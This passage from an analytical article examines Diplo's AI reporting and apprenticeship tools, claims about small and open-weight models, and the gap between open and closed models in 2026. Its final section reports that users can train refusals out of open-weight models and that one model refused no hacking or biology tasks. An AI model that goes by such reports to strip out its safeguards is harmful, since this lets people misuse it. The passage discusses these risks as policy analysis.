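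The students' text is inventive. It would turn the Internet Governance Forum into a "Digital Cooperation Forum" and create a yearly award, the Golden Router, with a trophy made of recycled electronic waste. But nothing in it shows which ideas or phrases came from the advisers. Diplo does not describe a comparison group, so the exercise cannot show that AI made anyone a better negotiator. The teacher who ran the exercise reported the students' opinions of it.

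In March 2024, Diplo had DiploAI write two drafts of the compact after a two-day dialogue in Geneva. The system worked from rapporteurs' notes, participants' exchanges with an AI assistant, and a few hundred texts in which experts had marked the relevant passages. Diplo ranked the texts by relevance, with the core documents on the compact first. Experts then corrected major hallucinations.

The longer draft, at 2,706 words, still contains two nearly identical promises that digital cooperation will be culturally sensitive and locally relevant. It also calls for bottom-up AI twice. Participants may well have asked for that, but Diplo had also hosted the discussion, taken the notes and picked the texts. An AI system built from an institution's own knowledge can easily reproduce that institution's opinions.

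### The AI Apprenticeship

Diplo also teaches others to build assistants. Its AI Apprenticeship borrows from Swiss vocational training, in which young people learn a trade largely by practising it. Diplo ran the course with 40 participants between October and December 2024. Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* (2025) describes the autumn 2025 edition, which lasted eight weeks, cost €990 and required at least four to six hours a week.

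After an introductory week, participants take three two-week modules. They spend the first week of each module on theory, such as what the weights in a model do, and the second working on their own AI assistant. They finish the project in the last week of the course. Kurbalija says anyone can make a first assistant in five minutes, but a good one takes at least two months.

In *Crafting AI*, Lamprecht recounts the third week from a participant's point of view. Participants had to choose subjects they knew well so they could tell whether the assistants' answers were right. Lamprecht planned one assistant on child safety in the metaverse and another to help her get through the many documents from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. She had to upload documents, write standing instructions for each assistant and choose a language model. She could later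 change the model with a click and keep the documents and instructions, which she saw as a way to retain ownership and control.

Diplo quotes satisfied participants from the Swiss foreign ministry, the World Health Organization and ECOWAS, the West African economic community. They say they learned the basics or lost their fear of experimenting, a reasonable result for an introductory course. But Diplo chose the quotations, and it does not say how many participants finished or whether their assistants are still in use.

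### In-house AI and 500 connections

Lamprecht credits both DiploAI and Google's Gemini with supporting her article, and Diplo uses a similar mixture. Kurbalija said in Riyadh that it was working with about twelve large language models, some of them internal experiments and others from OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers. Diplo's software sends one of these models the relevant paragraphs from its annotated documents. Kurbalija later said that everything Diplo had was based on open source, which may be true of the platform and the databases but not of OpenAI's commercial models or Gemini. When a professor from South Korea asked whether Diplo would disclose its methods and settings, Kurbalija promised to add a link about the models.

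In the January 2026 webinar that Digital Watch transcribed, Kurbalija said that Diplo was running small language models on its own servers and developing in-house AI. He did not name the models or say which tasks they handled. He estimated that Diplo had close to 500 API connections, called this "a huge vulnerability" and asked the audience not to attack. He feared that attackers could use such connections as back doors, and that the digital industry would collapse if somebody cut them all.

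Both statements can be true, because Diplo may run the platform while outside companies supply some of the models. Kurbalija did not say how many of the 500 connections lead to language models, and some may do simpler jobs, such as copying names from a web form to a mailing list. Diplo still has to secure each connection, and the company at the other end may raise its prices, withdraw a model or go offline.

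Diplo can limit that kind of damage by switching models. Confidentiality hardly matters for UN speeches that anybody can watch, but any part of DiploAI that sends private notes like Ana's and Marko's to OpenAI or Google fails Kurbalija's own test of local control. A stricter arrangement is possible, since the French foreign ministry runs its language system on local models and servers, according to Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats*.

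### What Diplo has not measured

Diplo, a small non-profit organisation, has built these tools and used them at large international meetings for more than two years. That is an achievement, but it does not show that the tools match or beat the alternatives. In its accounts of the projects, Diplo gives no error rates, systematic user studies or running costs, and does not compare its reports with those of a commercial meeting tool or a general chatbot given the same transcript. The only price it gives is the course fee, so it provides no figures to support Kurbalija's claim that bottom-up AI is affordable.

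Much of the praise for the reporting tool comes from people watching a demonstration. Eugenio Garcia of the Brazilian foreign ministry, who once spent his days summarising speeches at the General Assembly, called it a public service. Wim Degezelle, a consultant to the forum, was impressed in 2023 that the tool had divided his remarks from that morning into three or four arguments and labelled the topics, though he admitted he hadn't read the text.

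Diplo could test its AI reports fairly cheaply, because it has expert summaries, AI reports and recordings of many of the same sessions from 2023. Outside reviewers could take thirty of these sessions, count the reversed claims and wrong attributions in the AI reports, and then run the recordings through an ordinary commercial summariser for comparison. The results would also be useful to future customers. Kurbalija said in 2024 that Diplo would probably soon launch a start-up in Geneva to offer its system to the UN, the EU and governments.

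## Can small, local and open models do what he claims?

The Google memo that Kurbalija cited in 2023, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", had leaked that May. In it, a Google researcher argued that neither company had a lasting advantage over people working with open models. Kurbalija repeated in Al Jazeera the memo's claim that these people were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

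Sums like $100 covered only fine-tuning, after Meta had already paid far more to train Llama. Of the two fine-tuned versions he had cited, Alpaca was trained on an OpenAI model's answers and Vicuna on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Both therefore owed part of their quality to the top-down systems they seemed to be catching up with. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested models made this way in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters liked the answers, but the models matched ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy.

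Llama 2, which Meta released a month after Kurbalija's article, was still far behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* combines four tests into one score and gives the largest Llama 2 model 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family then used in the free ChatGPT. Open models closed that gap in July 2024 with a version of Llama that had 405 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the models the memo celebrated. Kurbalija was right that open models were catching up, but they needed another year and a very large model to do it.

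### The gap in December 2026

The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index of AI tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which an earlier Claude Fable had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

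The gap is somewhat wider by other measures. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle an institution's own work.

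The gap also depends on the task. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi beat Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, by 73% to 70% at operating business software. On a scientific computing test, Kimi scored 38.1, against 63.3 for Opus and 68.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Wen Zhou (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT Home, describes a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 real work sessions, in which Kimi came first among the open models but thirteenth overall.

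### Open is not the same as local

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly anyone can run it at home. The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Eight billion parameters at 4 bits each need about 4 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which need 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits or 5,600 at 16 bits, not counting memory for the user's documents. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, according to Wen Zhou. That speeds up the calculation, but the system still needs quick access to the rest because the next piece may use different ones.

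According to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, mid-range phones can run models with 7 billion parameters, and the most expensive phones can run models with 13 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, those models take up 3.5 and 6.5 gigabytes. So Kurbalija was right to bet in January that small models would run on phones in 2026, although Kimi is 400 times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model.

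An institution with its own server room can run a better model than a phone can, though not one as good as the overall leader. According to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Firefox maker Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server was ten points below the leader on a widely used index in September, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below. The three-month gap applies to a model that most ministries would have to use on somebody else's machines.

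The cost of running a model locally complicates the claim that bottom-up AI is affordable. Franzen gives Moonshot's price as $2 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Kimi and $10 for every million it generates, about half what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. But customers get that price by sending their text to Moonshot, the kind of connection Kurbalija warns against. An institution that runs a model itself must buy hardware and employ people to maintain it. Mozilla reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models and 24% named maintenance, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Teams also got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools for installing and running them. A large ministry can afford these costs more easily than a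 mission with three diplomats.

### How much ability do people need?

Kurbalija inferred from his own vocabulary of at most 4,000 words that most people have little use for the largest models. He also guessed that nobody uses more than 50 ways of framing an issue. Digital Watch's *The reality behind AI hype* summarises a blog post in which he argues that small, specialised systems can already draft emails, summarise meetings and classify documents.

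Vocabulary is a poor measure of what a task demands. The question "Is this treaty in force for Chile?" contains no difficult words, but answering it requires finding the clause on entry into force, checking when Chile ratified and noticing any later withdrawal. Vocabulary also takes up little of a model's memory. If a model stored 4,000 words as 4,000 numbers each, they would fill 16 million parameters, or 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the other parameters are used to relate words to one another and to store what the model has learned about the world. A tool that summarises Kurbalija's meetings also has to handle the words other participants use.

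Kurbalija's list of everyday tasks supports his claim better than his word count does. *The Big Ones Scare Me* describes small offline models that answer questions from one authoritative document, such as a primary-school curriculum from Senegal. Because the document supplies the facts, the model only has to find the relevant part and explain it. *Small AI models gain traction around the world* gives an even more modest example, a three-watt device that spots pools of water where mosquitoes may breed. But it also quotes a specialist who says developers need big models to create the small ones.

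Small models have more trouble when the answer is spread over many documents, and so do some large open ones. Mozilla cites a test in which a model must find several facts in a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A ministry can avoid much of this problem by having a search program pick out a few relevant passages. That works for a question about one clause, but less well for one about how the country's position on fishing has shifted over twenty years. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, notes that governments often have not worked out which uses can rely on "good enough" AI and which need the most advanced models.

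Kurbalija makes a similar argument about money. In the January webinar he said that 80% of AI investment goes into hardware and brings only marginal improvements, while the other 20% brings 80% of the impact. He calls this the "AI Pareto paradox", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. He concludes that organisations should invest in people and in the way they work, according to *The limits of raw computing power in AI*, Digital Watch's summary of his blog post on the subject.

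That is reasonable advice for an organisation that can already get a good model, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. He gave no source for them in the webinar and did not say whether "impact" meant profit, time saved or something else. The two kinds of spending also depend on each other, since annotations are of little use without a model that somebody has paid to train.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a more careful version of his argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They calculate that each addition of computing power improves text prediction less than the last, so cheap models should eventually come close to the best ones. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) adds that better hardware and algorithms have already narrowed the lead that comes from big training budgets.

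A small difference in reliability can matter a great deal in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, they perform almost equally well on a single question. But in a task of 100 steps where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%.

### His forecasts for 2026

When Kurbalija spoke of a plateau in January 2026, he meant that adding more Nvidia chips would not produce better answers. Many researchers shared some of his doubts. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass human cognition. But models can improve quickly without reaching that level, as they did in 2026.

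The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

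Kurbalija had deliberately left agents off his list of the year's critical developments. Kimi's results suggest why someone could have missed the change. Between its July and October versions, its score on a hard physics test rose only from 23% to 25%, but its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. Moonshot made the October version by training the July model further, which gives some support to Kurbalija's view that size isn't all that matters.

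His better reason for doubting that agents would transform work within the year was that people and organisations change slowly. He was wrong about the technology but largely right about how fast organisations would adopt it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Gallup found in November that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day, while 53% used it at least a few times a year (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

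His forecast that AI would become a commodity was partly right. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, has fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. But that same month, DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for the text its model writes. An institution that has downloaded the weights can avoid such an increase if it has the machines to run them.

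### Who supplies the parts?

Open weights protect a user from some kinds of dependence. The Stanford memo mentions that the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable, and that people abroad saw this as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". Nobody can switch off a copy of Kimi on a ministry's server. But the ministry still relies on Moonshot or a competitor for the next version, and on foreign factories for the chips.

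Chinese companies built seven of the eight popular open models that Mozilla counted on OpenRouter. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. A ministry can therefore run such a model privately and still not know which texts shaped its answers about Taiwan, for example.

Some of these models may also owe part of their ability to American ones, as Alpaca and Vicuna did. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington considered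 distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If American companies prevent distillation, models already downloaded will keep working, but later ones may fall further behind.

France's well-funded foreign ministry runs an AI system, DiploIA, in two data centres of its own. Slator reports that the system has been in use since May 2025, handles about 100 languages, and can transcribe and translate an hour of speech in a couple of minutes. The ministry left out a chatbot because its staff had not asked for one. DiploIA is good evidence that local AI works for a well-defined task, though the praise for it comes from the ministry and one of its ambassadors. It offers little evidence about whether a local model can give good political advice, or whether a poorer ministry could afford the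 data centres.

Switzerland went further with Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Mozilla praises the Swiss for publishing the weights, the data and the training code. Outsiders can therefore inspect how the developers made the model, which they can't do with Kimi. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and needs about 35 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so a single well-equipped machine can run it. But the Swiss trained it on a public supercomputer with thousands of Nvidia chips, and few small states have such a machine.

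*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and skilled staff. It rates EU countries as leaders in all these areas except computing hardware. It recommends that governments list their dependencies, use several suppliers and insist on being able to switch between them. This advice is close to Kurbalija's fallback of common standards.

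Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, is much more hostile to national AI projects. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments spending billions to copy systems that will soon be out of date, and calls the result "synchronized mediocrity". He has an obvious interest in countries buying American technology. Still, his main point is hard to use against Kurbalija, who also told Ruritania not to put a large language model first. Helberg even agrees that each nation should keep the accumulated knowledge of its firms and institutions. But he wants nations to build on shared platforms, and does not address whether a platform's owner might learn from that knowledge too.

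Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who left Meta in 2026, supports Kurbalija's side. In a talk at the UN in June, summarised in Richardson's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, LeCun argued that most countries cannot afford to build their own large models, so they need open platforms to prevent a handful of American and Chinese assistants from controlling what everybody reads. He is advising Project Tapestry, in which each country would keep its cultural material at home and send only numerical parameters to a shared model. That resembles Kurbalija's idea that communities should decide when to contribute their patterns to humanity. The approach isn't completely private, because researchers have shown that such parameters can sometimes reveal parts of the texts used to produce them.

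### Misuse and concentrated power

In 2023 Kurbalija wrote that bottom-up AI could address most of the fears behind that spring's call to pause AI development, which Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had signed. He has a good case on privacy and dependence on one supplier, but open weights can make the problem of deliberate misuse worse.

A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, close an attacker's account and correct its filters when they fail. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people download, and users can train the refusals away. Some open models rarely refuse such requests even without that training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the tasks it was given in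 offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology.

These models are also getting better at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models in this area. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. In the same month, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

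A half-year delay gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use an open model of similar strength. It does not help organisations that are slow to install the fixes. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that nobody can now keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

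LeCun thinks these fears are overstated. He told the UN audience that today's language models are not yet smart, and so not dangerous, and that defensive uses tend to keep pace with attacks. The Firefox result counts against the first claim. His stronger reply is that restrictions are also dangerous. If only a few companies may hold powerful models, they and their governments decide who can use them, and the block on Fable shows that a government will use that power. Defenders in poorer countries may lose access. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

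Much of this dispute concerns very large models, which a farmers' cooperative could not run. A government could require tests for hacking and biological misuse before a company publishes the weights of its most powerful model, and exempt a 7-billion-parameter model used for crop advice. This rule would have little effect on the cooperative at first, but it would become a problem as developers make small models more capable and some reach the level at which the tests apply.
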